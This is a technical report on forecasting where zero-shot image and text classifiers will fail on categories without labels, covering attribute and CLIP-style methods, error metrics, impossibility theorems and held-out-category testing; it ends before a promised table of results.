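# Predicting where a zero-shot classifier will fail on categories that have no labelled data

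## Zero-shot classifiers and what is known before any labels arrive

A zero-shot classifier assigns inputs to categories for which it has no labelled examples, only names, attributes or descriptions. For example, someone sorting butterfly photographs can type "monarch" and "viceroy" into the model and get an answer for every photograph without labelling any, but the model does not provide an error rate for those answers.

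*Will It Zero-Shot?* (Robbins, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a model might fail to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys: both words have meanings unrelated to butterflies, the two insects look alike, and the model's training images may be mislabelled. The class names also don't indicate whether the user has in mind pinned specimens in good light or blurred phone pictures.

With a few hundred labelled photographs, the user could measure the errors directly. Often there are none, because the species is rare or because the user wants to know whether the project is worth the cost of labelling. The user can instead try to predict the errors from a signal, a number computed without labels for the categories in question. How well a signal can predict errors depends on how the classifier reaches its answers.

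A category is seen if labelled examples of it are available for training or testing, and unseen if the user will apply the model to it but no labelled examples exist. "Unseen" describes the user's labels, so a model trained on web pages may well have been trained on thousands of captioned images of monarchs. Older research was stricter. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, count it as a violation if even the network that extracts image features was trained on the test categories. That rule is nearly impossible to enforce for web-trained models. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a comparison of text classifiers on 22 public datasets, avoided models whose documentation lists those datasets as supervised training data, but acknowledges that undocumented overlap may remain.

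### Classifiers that detect attributes

An attribute is a property shared across categories, such as "striped", that an input either has or lacks. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training images. They collected over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal to match an existing table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes.

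Their best-known method, direct attribute prediction, starts with the seen categories. On these one trains an attribute detector for every attribute: a classifier that outputs the probability that an image shows it. A new image then goes through all the detectors, and the method compares their outputs with the attribute list of each unseen category. Xian and colleagues write the choice of category as

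$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(a_m^{c}\mid x)}{p(a_m^{c})}$$

Here *x* is the image, *M* is the number of attributes, and $a_m^{c}$ is the yes-or-no entry for attribute *m* in category *c*'s list. The numerator is the probability of that entry according to the detector, which is the detector's output if the entry is yes and one minus that output if it is no. The denominator is the fraction of seen categories that have the same entry. Suppose that one seen category in ten is striped and the stripe detector returns 0.3. Although 0.3 is low, it is three times the base rate, so a striped category gets a factor of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and an unstriped one gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

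The example table is a class-attribute matrix for three animals, with invented figures. Each entry is the share of a category's images that show a given attribute.

| Category | Striped | Hooves visible | Black-and-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Okapi | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Tapir | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

These are facts about photographs rather than animals. Every zebra has hooves, but grass or the edge of the frame hides them in three pictures out of ten. A table of what people associate with an animal, like the one Lampert and colleagues used, may not match what photographs of it show.

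The formula wants yes or no, so the shares have to be rounded. Zebra becomes yes, yes, yes and okapi becomes yes, yes, no. Tapir becomes no, no and a toss-up, since some tapirs are black and white and others brown; call it yes. Now take a photograph of an okapi on which the three detectors return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and assume that half of the seen categories have each attribute, so that the denominators cancel. The products are:

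- okapi: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- zebra: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216
- tapir: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016

Okapi gets the higher score. If the picture loses colour at dusk and the black-and-white detector returns 0.6 instead of 0.4, the zebra and okapi scores swap and the answer is wrong. A single detector decides between them because their attribute lists, after rounding, differ in only one entry. Multiplying the detector outputs also treats every attribute as separate evidence. If the stripe and black-and-white detectors both respond to strong contrast, the formula counts that contrast twice.

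Xian and colleagues note that direct attribute prediction performs poorly compared with later methods, and they include it because it was historically so widely used. It still has one advantage for forecasting errors, because one can measure each attribute detector's error rate separately on seen categories.

### Classifiers that compare vectors

Embedding-based classifiers compare vectors instead of using yes-or-no questions. They turn the input into one vector, represent each category by another, called its prototype, and choose the category whose prototype best matches the input.

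Xian and colleagues compare several methods that learn this match from seen categories. These methods score an image *x* against a category *y* as $\theta(x)^{T}W\phi(y)$, where θ(*x*) holds the image's features, φ(*y*) holds what is known about the category without examples, such as its attribute list, and *W* is a matrix fitted on the seen categories. *W* maps the attribute list into the space of image features, so *W*φ(*y*) serves as a prototype for the category. This mapping is not guaranteed to hold for a category that was not used to fit *W*.

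Vision-language models (VLMs) learn the match from captions instead. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder map images and text into one vector space. As Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, the original model was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Training moved each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

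To build a classifier, the user writes one or more prompts per category, such as "a photo of a monarch butterfly", and the text encoder turns each into a vector of length one. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging these vectors to get the prototype. With *J* prompts for category *k*, and *v* for the vector of the input image, the prototype and the predicted probability are

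$$t_k=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}t_{kj},\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp\left(s\cos(v,t_k)\right)}{\sum_{i}\exp\left(s\cos(v,t_i)\right)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical. The second formula, the softmax, turns the cosines into positive numbers that add up to 1. The scale *s* is learned during training, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives it as 100 for CLIP.

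A scale of 100 turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. If a photograph has cosine 0.30 with the monarch prototype and 0.28 with the viceroy prototype, the softmax gives 88% to monarch. Adding a third butterfly with cosine 0.29 to the list lowers monarch to 67%, though the photograph is the same. With the original two names, a picture of a bicycle with cosines 0.17 and 0.15 also gets 88% for monarch, because only the differences between cosines affect the result. The probability is therefore relative to the list of names, and 88% does not imply a 12% error rate.

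### General models that follow a written instruction

General multimodal and language models can now also act as zero-shot classifiers when the user lists the category names in a prompt and asks for one of them. The wording of the prompt can keep the model from expressing doubt. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout had to choose among the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The instructions included "If uncertain, guess the most likely class" and barred any mention of uncertainty.

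Such models write free text, so their answers may not be on the list. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, put all 1,000 names into the prompt. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when they counted answers that were not on the list as errors, and 52.7% when they replaced each of these answers with the listed name nearest to it in a text-embedding space. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the replacement raised the score by only one point, from 75.4% to 76.4%.

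The prompting procedure can matter even more. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of 200 bird species. In one procedure, the model compared five species descriptions at a time, and the best match went into the next round with four new ones. In another, it saw all 200 descriptions at once. Accuracy was 53.0% with rounds of five and 15.2% with the single long prompt, using the same weights and descriptions. A forecast of how well the model recognises birds in general would have been useless here, so a forecaster has to specify the prompt and the procedure along with the model.

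For text, Aarab compares prompted language models with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, embedding models, and rerankers, which score how well a document fits a query. The comparison uses macro F1. This metric gives each category a score that combines the share of its members the model finds with the share of the model's assignments to it that are correct, then averages the scores over categories. The best reranker reached 0.72 across the 22 datasets, and language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 0.67. At that level, the models must be classifying many categories poorly, but the average does not show which ones.

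### The evidence at hand

Before any labels arrive for the unseen categories, the user can draw on labelled data for seen categories, category metadata (whatever is known about a category without examples) and the model itself.

Labelled data let a user measure a model's accuracy, but only on the categories that have labels. A user with labelled swallowtails can measure how well a model classifies swallowtails, but has to infer how well it classifies monarchs if none are labelled. Much of the research on signals tries to make that inference more reliable.

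Metadata take less work to produce than labelled examples. Xian and colleagues point out that people annotate attributes once per category instead of once per image. Where nobody has annotated attributes, word vectors or a category's place in a hierarchy can be used instead. Language models now write metadata too. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026), a large model uses no labelled examples to write a definition for each label and rules for telling apart pairs of labels that it might confuse. A smaller model then uses these definitions and rules to classify text.

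A category's name can be more useful to a classifier than a careful description. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' bird test, GPT-4o identified 35.0% of pictures correctly when it had only descriptions of the species, and 70.5% when the descriptions included the names. Another model had compiled each description from ten pictures of the species. A user with no pictures could not have made these descriptions, so 35.0% may overstate what descriptions alone can do.

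A category's name can also mislead, because the people who assigned the labels may have used it in an unusual sense. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories, and its "budget" category includes campaign contribution requests and check stubs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore tests language models with three prompts: the category names alone, dictionary definitions, and definitions based on the documents actually in each category. Nobody could write the third prompt from the names or a dictionary alone.

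Users can run the model on any text or image and, if it is open, can also measure the distances between prototypes. Users can measure less with a closed model. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried asking a model whether each description fit the picture and ranking the categories by the probability of "Yes", but this works only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

In the strict case, which is the main one here, the user has no inputs from the unseen categories, labelled or unlabelled. Some zero-shot methods train with unlabelled images of the test categories, and Xian and colleagues class these separately as "transductive". In the strict case, the user has to infer anything that depends on how the new inputs look. This applies to both transfer error, where what the model learned on seen categories does not hold on unseen ones, and description error, where the metadata do not distinguish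 two unseen categories.

### Four things one may want to predict

"Will it work?" can mean several things, and a signal may be good for one of them and worthless for another.

In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) posed the problem of predicting the average accuracy of many VLMs across a whole task from only the category names and a short description of the task, so that a user can choose among models. This average depends on how the categories are weighted. Suppose a model is right on 90% of monarchs and 50% of viceroys. Weighting both species equally, as Xian and colleagues recommend for unbalanced data, gives 70%. Weighting them by their frequency in a meadow where 95% of the butterflies are monarchs and the rest are viceroys gives 88%.

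Robbins and colleagues forecast accuracy per category. This shows the user which categories the model is likely to handle poorly, but not which labels the misclassified inputs receive. In the meadow just described, 9.5% of all butterflies are monarchs that the model labels as viceroys, and another 2.5% are viceroys that it labels correctly. About four out of five "viceroy" labels are therefore wrong, although the model finds half of the real viceroys.

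To predict where a zero-shot classifier will fail, one needs to know which pairs of categories it confuses. These confusions also explain why accuracy on a category changes with the other categories on the list. When Kisel and colleagues gave models four names to choose from, accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options came from another classifier's typical confusions than when they were picked at random. A monarch butterfly is easy to recognise when the other options are a brimstone, a peacock and a cabbage white, but a forecast based on that list may not hold for a different one.

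Finally, a user may want to know which individual inputs the classifier will get wrong, so that a person can check them. Before any inputs arrive, the user can only choose a rule for flagging them, such as setting aside every photograph whose two highest cosine similarities are within 0.01 of each other, and estimate from seen categories how many errors the rule would catch.

### How researchers score a signal

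Nobody can check a forecast on categories that have no labels. Researchers therefore test their forecasts on labelled categories. They make the forecast without using the labels, then use the labels to measure the real accuracy and compare the two. Robbins and colleagues did this on ten image datasets. Zohar and colleagues evaluated 35 models on 23 datasets, 805 combinations in all, to get real accuracies to compare with their forecasts.

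Two measures do most of the work. Rank correlation (Spearman's version, unless otherwise stated) asks whether the signal puts the categories in the right order. It runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Mean absolute error asks how far the forecast accuracies are from the real ones, on average and regardless of direction. Here are both on five categories, with invented figures:

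| Category | Forecast accuracy | Real accuracy | Forecast rank | Real rank | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Peacock | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Red admiral | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Monarch | 0.70 | 0.65 | 4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Viceroy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

For *n* categories without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

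where *d* is the difference between a category's two ranks. Four categories are off by one place, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. The absolute errors add up to 0.60, which makes a mean of 0.12.

Forecasts can rank categories well and still be too high. The rank correlation here is 0.8, but the forecast accuracy for viceroys was 0.60 and the actual accuracy was 0.35. Lowering every forecast by 0.12 would cut the mean absolute error to 0.084 and leave the correlation unchanged, because rank correlation depends only on order. Conversely, forecasting 0.67 for every category gets the average exactly right, but the mean absolute error is 0.164 and the rank correlation is undefined because all the forecasts are tied.

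Five categories are also too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to order them, eight reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or better, so a worthless signal would reach that level by chance about once in fifteen tries. Robbins and colleagues also warn that rank correlation is unstable where a model classifies nearly every category well, because the order then depends on tiny differences between categories.

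Many signals start out as scores on an arbitrary scale, which can rank categories but cannot be read as percentages. Researchers convert these scores to percentages by fitting a model on other data. Zohar and colleagues use linear regression, while Robbins and colleagues use beta regression, a variant for quantities between 0 and 1, which they fit on all datasets but one and test on the one left out. How good the conversion is depends on how much the new task resembles the old ones, and a signal with a respectable rank correlation can still give poor percentages.

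When a signal seems to have misjudged a category, the error may instead be in the revealed labels. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet images. About 38% showed objects from more than one category, and 4% showed none of the listed categories. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% against the original labels and 82.4% against the new ones, which accept several right answers for some images and any answer where no listed category fits.

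## Why no signal can guarantee the error on unseen categories

Suppose a wildlife project has labelled photographs of zebras, tigers, horses and forty other animals, but none of okapis. It trains a stripe detector on the labelled animals. Its class-attribute matrix lists stripes as visible in 80% of okapi photographs, which is plausible, although an okapi has stripes only on its legs and hindquarters.

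Two worlds can have the same matrix, labelled photographs and trained classifier, yet differ in how accurately the classifier labels okapis. In one, the cameras catch okapis from the side in good light, the detector responds to the stripes, and the classifier labels 90% of okapis correctly. In the other, most pictures show one striped leg behind leaves. The detector learned stripes from whole flanks, so it misses the stripes on a leg, and the classifier gets 20% right. The matrix is the same because stripes are visible in 80% of the pictures in both worlds.

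A signal is a calculation on the labelled data, the metadata and the model. Since these are the same in both worlds, the signal has the same value in both and leads to the same forecast. A forecast of 55% accuracy would be 35 points off in either world, and any other forecast would be further off in one of them. More pictures of zebras would not help, because they too would be the same in both worlds. A better forecast requires an assumption about okapi photographs that does not come from the project's data.

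The argument also holds for a VLM trained on thousands of captioned okapi images. The two worlds then differ only in the pictures the user will take, for example zoo portraits in one and infrared camera-trap shots in the other.

A forecast that accuracy will be between 0 and 100% is always correct but useless. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that a similar trade-off applies to prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. They construct two situations with the same labelled data and unlabelled inputs, but where one category needs a different cut-off in each situation to get onto the list. Without labels from the new situation, a rule can reach the chosen rate in both only if its lists are longer than necessary in one of them.

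### Unlabelled inputs do not settle the matter

Looking at the new photographs sometimes shows which world one is in, but not always. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with unlimited labelled data from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting without assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each new input.

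They illustrate this with two bell curves, but butterflies can show the same thing. Suppose a classifier calls every yellow butterfly a brimstone and every pale one a cabbage white. In the labelled data, half the butterflies belong to each species, 60% of brimstones look yellow and 90% of cabbage whites look pale, so the classifier is right 75% of the time. In a new, unlabelled batch, 55% of the butterflies are yellow, up from 35% in the labelled data.

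If brimstones have become more common and each species looks as it did before, brimstones must make up 90% of the batch, and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 63%. If instead a yellow butterfly is still 86% likely to be a brimstone and a pale one still 69% likely to be a white, accuracy is 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 0.69, or about 78%. The unlabelled batch is the same in both cases. This problem is easier than the zero-shot one because both species have labelled examples from the old setting.

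### The part of the error that has a limit

*Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) splits an attribute-based classifier's error into transfer error, which comes from the attribute detectors, and description error, which comes from the rule that turns their outputs into a category.

Without labelled examples of the unseen categories or strong assumptions, nothing limits transfer error, which is the detectors' error on those categories. Description error has a limit because it depends on the class-attribute matrix, which the user already has. Mazzetto and colleagues use the matrix alone to compute the lowest error rate that any rule could guarantee if the detectors were perfect.

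Even so, the matrix does not fix the description error. Mazzetto and colleagues give an example with two equally common categories, A and B, and two attributes, where half the members of each category have each attribute. All four entries in the matrix are 0.5. At least two arrangements fit it:

| Attributes present | A, arrangement 1 | B, arrangement 1 | A, arrangement 2 | B, arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
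| Both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under arrangement 1, counting the attributes classifies every item correctly. Under arrangement 2, the attributes carry no information about the category, so any rule is wrong half the time. A user who has only the matrix cannot tell which arrangement holds, but knows that a good enough rule can keep the error to 50%.

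On real image collections, the errors of standard methods were often well above the computed limit. Mazzetto and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the detectors did not transfer perfectly. They also generated artificial data in the worst arrangement that each matrix allows, using the same distribution for training and testing, which left little transfer error. The methods' errors were then close to the limit. This fits their explanation, but it does not show how much of the gap on real images is due to transfer error.

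For CLIP-type models, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, divide the error differently, into three parts. The first, prompt bias, arises when the user's prompts differ from the captions that actually go with a category. The second, residual dependence, is information about the category that is in the image but not in its caption. For example, a viceroy has a black line across its hindwing, which the caption "orange butterfly on a thistle" does not mention. The third is estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of training pairs and prompts.

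Their bound assumes that a given image would get the same kinds of caption in use as in pretraining. Measuring prompt bias and residual dependence directly also requires images with both captions and labels. Mehta and Harchaoui had such images for ImageNet categories, and found that prompts drawn from a category's real captions outperformed 18 standard templates once there were about ten per category. In one test with 50 categories, the gain for a small model was almost 15 percentage points. A user with no labelled monarchs has no set of real monarch captions and so cannot tell how much the templates reduce accuracy.

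### What the early guarantees assumed

The assumptions behind proofs that zero-shot classification works show what a guarantee requires. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues gave what they believed was the first such proof in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009). In their setup, each category has a unique code made up of yes-or-no attributes. A separate detector predicts each attribute of an input, and the classifier picks the category whose code differs from the predicted code in the fewest places. The more a category's code differs from the closest other code, the more detector mistakes the classifier can tolerate.

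Let *p* be the number of attributes and τ the number of mistakes that a category can tolerate. The probability of recognising an unseen category is then at least

$$(1-\delta)^p\cdot \mathrm{BinoCDF}(\tau;\,p,\,\tau/p)\cdot(1-\gamma)$$

The first factor is the probability that training gives every detector an error rate of at most τ/*p*. The second is the probability that such detectors make no more than τ mistakes on one input. The third is 1 − γ, where γ is the risk that a wrong category's code lies within τ mistakes. With ten attributes (*p* = 10), τ = 2, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the factors are 0.90, 0.68 and 0.95. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 58%, even though each detector is right at least 80% of the time.

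That 58% holds only if the detectors' error rates stay the same on the new category, which assumes no transfer error. Mazzetto and colleagues object to three further assumptions: that each attribute can be learned independently, that every member of a category has the same code, and that the categories are a sample from one distribution. The second assumption fails, for example, when one zebra's hooves are hidden in the grass and another's are visible, because the two then have different codes.

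Palatucci and colleagues tried the approach on brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 words. The classifier predicted the answers to 218 questions about a word, such as "can you hold it?", and compared them with the answers people had given. Given two words left out of training, it chose the correct one 80.9% of the time. When it had to find a left-out word among 941 nouns, it usually did well on animals, tools and vehicles. It often did poorly on furniture and insects, even though the training data included four other insects for each one left out.

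Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, looked for a guarantee in domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one source of data and applied to another. Their classifier uses a fitted matrix to score an image against a category's attribute vector, as in the embedding methods described earlier. They treat each pair of an image and an attribute vector as one input. The inputs from seen and unseen categories then follow different distributions, even if the images themselves come from the same one.

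If the unseen categories have the same attribute vectors as the seen ones, the two distributions coincide. The ordinary guarantee for a classifier tested on data like its training data then applies, as long as one classifier of this type can label both without error. At the other extreme, every seen vector is orthogonal to every unseen one. Because attribute values are never negative, no seen category then shares an attribute with an unseen one. For example, the seen categories might have only fur, hooves and tails, and the unseen ones only wings and antennae. The bound on the error rate then exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out, and Mazzetto and colleagues describe the worst-case error as arbitrarily large. In Romera-Paredes and Torr's own method, this happens because the formula gives every unseen category a score of exactly zero for any image, so they all tie.

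Real problems fall in between. Romera-Paredes and Torr left open how to compute the distance between the two distributions from the attribute vectors alone. A way to do this would help someone who has only those vectors. They also assumed that the images of seen and unseen categories come from the same distribution, and acknowledged that this may often be false.

### The term that needs the missing labels

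The standard domain-adaptation bound has a more basic problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, apart from a term for sample size,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error of classifier *h* on the labelled source data, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$, the quantity we want to predict, is its error on the target data. The distance *d* measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, counting only differences that classifiers of the chosen type can detect. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type can reach.

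A user in the strict zero-shot case can measure the source error, but measuring *d* requires inputs from the unseen categories, and calculating λ requires their labels. With those labels, the user could measure the error on the unseen categories directly and would not need a bound.

λ can be large even when the two sets of inputs look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that works with house numbers. Every odd number is labelled "no" and every even number "yes". The classifier can only choose a cut-off and answer "yes" below it. If it is trained on a street's odd numbers, it learns to answer "no" everywhere and gets the even numbers wrong. Odd and even numbers are spread along the street in almost the same way, no house changes its label, and each side of the street has a perfect cut-off. But the two sides need different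 cut-offs, so λ is close to 1. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee success from similar inputs and an unchanged labelling rule alone.

### Three assumptions that signals rely on

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also recommends using assumptions that a subject expert could judge for a particular task. The signals in the rest of this report rely mainly on three assumptions, and someone who knows the categories can usually give some indication of whether each one holds.

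One assumption is that the unseen categories resemble a random draw from the same source as the seen ones. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) shows that one can estimate from a subset of categories how average accuracy will change as the list grows, if the categories are independent draws from one population and the classifier learns a separate scoring function for each. But categories often lack labels for a reason, such as being rare or hard to identify, and then they are not a random draw.

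In *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023) note that people often choose training categories for convenience, and that the mix of categories can change later, as when the neighbourhood changes around a building that uses face recognition. They analyse a model with two types of category, each easiest to separate by different features. If most training categories are of one type, training can favour the features that separate that type. Accuracy then drops when most new categories are of the other type, even though the images within each category haven't changed.

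Another assumption is that attribute detectors keep their error rates on unseen categories. This fails when an attribute looks different in those categories. *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning* (2015) gives the example of tails, which look very different on zebras and pigs. The classifier was trained on zebras and other animals but not on pigs. Its attribute estimates for pig pictures were far from the pig's entry in the attribute table, while its estimates for zebra pictures were close to the zebra's entry.

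Detectors can also rely on other attributes that tend to occur with the one they are meant to detect. If every striped animal in training is also high in contrast, a "stripe" detector may really be a contrast detector and miss the stripes on a brown okapi. *Addressing Target Shift in Zero-shot Learning using Grouped Adversarial Learning* (Chemmengath, Paul and colleagues, 2020) reports that such correlations change in most practical settings and that this reduces accuracy. The paper estimates the change from the attribute lists of the unseen categories, which can give a user some warning of this failure. The lists would not show when an attribute itself looks different in an unseen category, as with the pig's tail.

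The remaining assumption is that categories with similar metadata also have similar inputs. The viceroy butterfly is a counterexample. It looks like the monarch but is more closely related to the red-spotted purple, a mostly dark blue butterfly in the same genus. A signal based on the family tree would therefore warn about confusing the viceroy with the red-spotted purple instead of the monarch. Shared words can also mislead. *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition* (2024) points out that "old" appears as rust on a car and as wrinkles on a person.

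A user can test the assumptions about detectors and metadata on seen categories, for example by hiding the labels of ten animals and checking whether the stripe detector works as well on them as on the rest. But applying the result to okapis requires assuming that okapis are like those ten animals. The random-draw assumption therefore matters even for signals that do not use it directly.

### Are the bad cases realistic?

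One could object that impossibility proofs depend on cases that never arise in practice. Similar objections have been made to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method does well on every problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that the theorems treat every possible labelling as equally likely, which would mean that training data are no evidence about any other data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

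The objection is partly right. Both okapi worlds are ordinary ways for photographs of an okapi to turn out, so the example does not assume that all labellings are equally likely. But one world may be more common than the other. If detectors carry over well to nine new animals out of ten, a forecast that assumes they will is useful, although it fails badly on the tenth. A proportion like this has to be measured by counting how often the forecasts were correct on real categories, because no proof supplies it.

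Researchers who prove impossibility results still try to forecast accuracy. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled inputs. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text collections. They add that the method must fail on some kinds of change in the data. Han and colleagues tested prediction sets on real changes in data and found that using old labels to set a separate cut-off for each category helped in some cases and failed in others.

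A signal therefore has to be judged by how well it has predicted errors on labelled categories, and it matters which categories those were. For someone with unlabelled moths, how well it worked on a hundred insect categories is probably better evidence than how well it worked on a thousand categories of household objects.

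## Rehearsing the test on held-out seen categories

The wildlife project has no labelled okapis, but it can treat one of its labelled animals as if it were unseen. It hides every photograph of a horse, trains the classifier on the other animals, adds the horse's attribute list and counts how many horse photographs get the right label. Doing the same with other animals gives accuracies for categories that played no part in training. This is cross-validation, except that the project holds out whole categories instead of single photographs:

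1. Choose several seen categories and hide all their labelled examples, keeping only the metadata.
2. Retrain every part of the classifier that used labels, this time without the hidden categories.
3. Have the classifier label the hidden examples, choosing from a list of names like the one it will have in use.
4. Record the accuracy on each hidden category and the wrong labels its examples received.
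5. Put the categories back, hide others, and repeat until each category has had several turns alongside different companions.

Step 2 covers more than the main training run. To hide zebras from direct attribute prediction, the user has to retrain the stripe detector without them and recompute the base rate of stripes. A VLM used as downloaded has neither of these to redo, so the user can test it on the labelled categories as it is. But if the user chose the prompt wording because it worked well on swallowtails, swallowtails no longer give a fair test.

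The list in step 3 can change the result greatly. ALE, one of the matrix-based methods that Xian and colleagues compared, labelled 62.5% of the test images correctly when it chose among the ten test animals, but only 14.0% when the list also included the forty training animals. If the classifier will have to choose among both seen and unseen names in use, the rehearsal list needs to include both.

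Ordinary cross-validation hides some zebra photographs and trains on the rest, so it measures accuracy on seen categories. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how misleading this kind of test can be. Fomin used 18 datasets to train classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with random examples held out and 0.912 with one whole dataset held out at a time. On the six datasets that allowed both kinds of test, hiding the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin held out datasets rather than categories, but zebra photographs left in training can help with hidden ones in much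 the same way.

Others have held out categories of harm. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) scores search queries by how many scam websites they are likely to return, and reports that its model also worked on kinds of scam missing from the training data. *Shieldstral* (2026) tests a text safety classifier on a second set of 90 harm categories, which cover similar kinds of harm to the training categories but differ in name and scope. Each test question asks about one category and is the same for texts that belong to it and texts that don't, so recognising harm in general is not enough to answer correctly. This is a good rehearsal for a customer who will reword the safety policy, but weaker evidence about a kind of harm that the training categories did not cover at all.

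### Which categories to hide

Choosing the held-out categories at random suits a user whose unseen categories are scattered among the seen ones, such as someone who has labelled half of a region's butterfly species without regard to kind. Even then, a random group may contain most of the blues and none of the whites. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) avoids this by dividing its categories into five groups, each with 20% of the categories from every broad class.

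Both schemes usually leave close relatives of a hidden category in training. When a user hides one swallowtail at random, the classifier still trains on the others. If the unseen categories are moths and the labelled ones are all butterflies, that rehearsal is too easy. A matched split instead hides whole groups, such as all the swallowtails. The aim is to make the hidden categories about as far from the remaining ones as the moths are from the butterflies, measured, for example, in steps in a category hierarchy.

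Xian and colleagues tested ten methods on ImageNet categories at different distances from the 1,000 used for training. The best method scored 9.3% on categories two steps away in the hierarchy and 2.3% on categories three steps away. The three-step test also had five times as many categories to choose from (7,678 against 1,509), which lowers accuracy by itself, so distance explains only part of the drop.

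Subject matter can be as good a guide as distance for choosing which categories to hold out. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 models that flag unsafe text in eight domains, such as finance and education. Which models did well varied between domains but was consistent across the subdomains within each one. Held-out financial categories are therefore probably better evidence than a random selection of categories for predicting performance on a new kind of financial harm.

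The categories used to tune a classifier cannot also be used to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a user tries ten equally good settings, and each measured accuracy is typically off by six points. If those errors were independent, the setting with the highest measured accuracy would appear about ten points more accurate than it is. Testing all ten on the same categories makes their errors more alike, which reduces the overestimate but usually doesn't eliminate it. Xian and colleagues therefore split 50 animal categories into three groups, using 27 to train the classifier, 13 to choose its settings and 10 to measure its accuracy.

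The rehearsal should also repeat the tuning for each split. SJE, another method that fits a matrix, scored 65.6% on one collection of animal photographs and 61.9% on another of the same animals. Xian and colleagues traced the difference to the settings chosen during tuning.

### Categories that leak through pretraining

Held-out categories are not unseen if the pretrained network has already trained on labelled pictures of them. Most zero-shot methods of the 2010s took their image features from a network trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet categories. Xian and colleagues noticed that those 1,000 included six of the ten test animals in the standard split of Lampert and colleagues' collection: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

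They drew up revised splits with no test category among the 1,000. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 13 methods they tested on both the original and revised splits.

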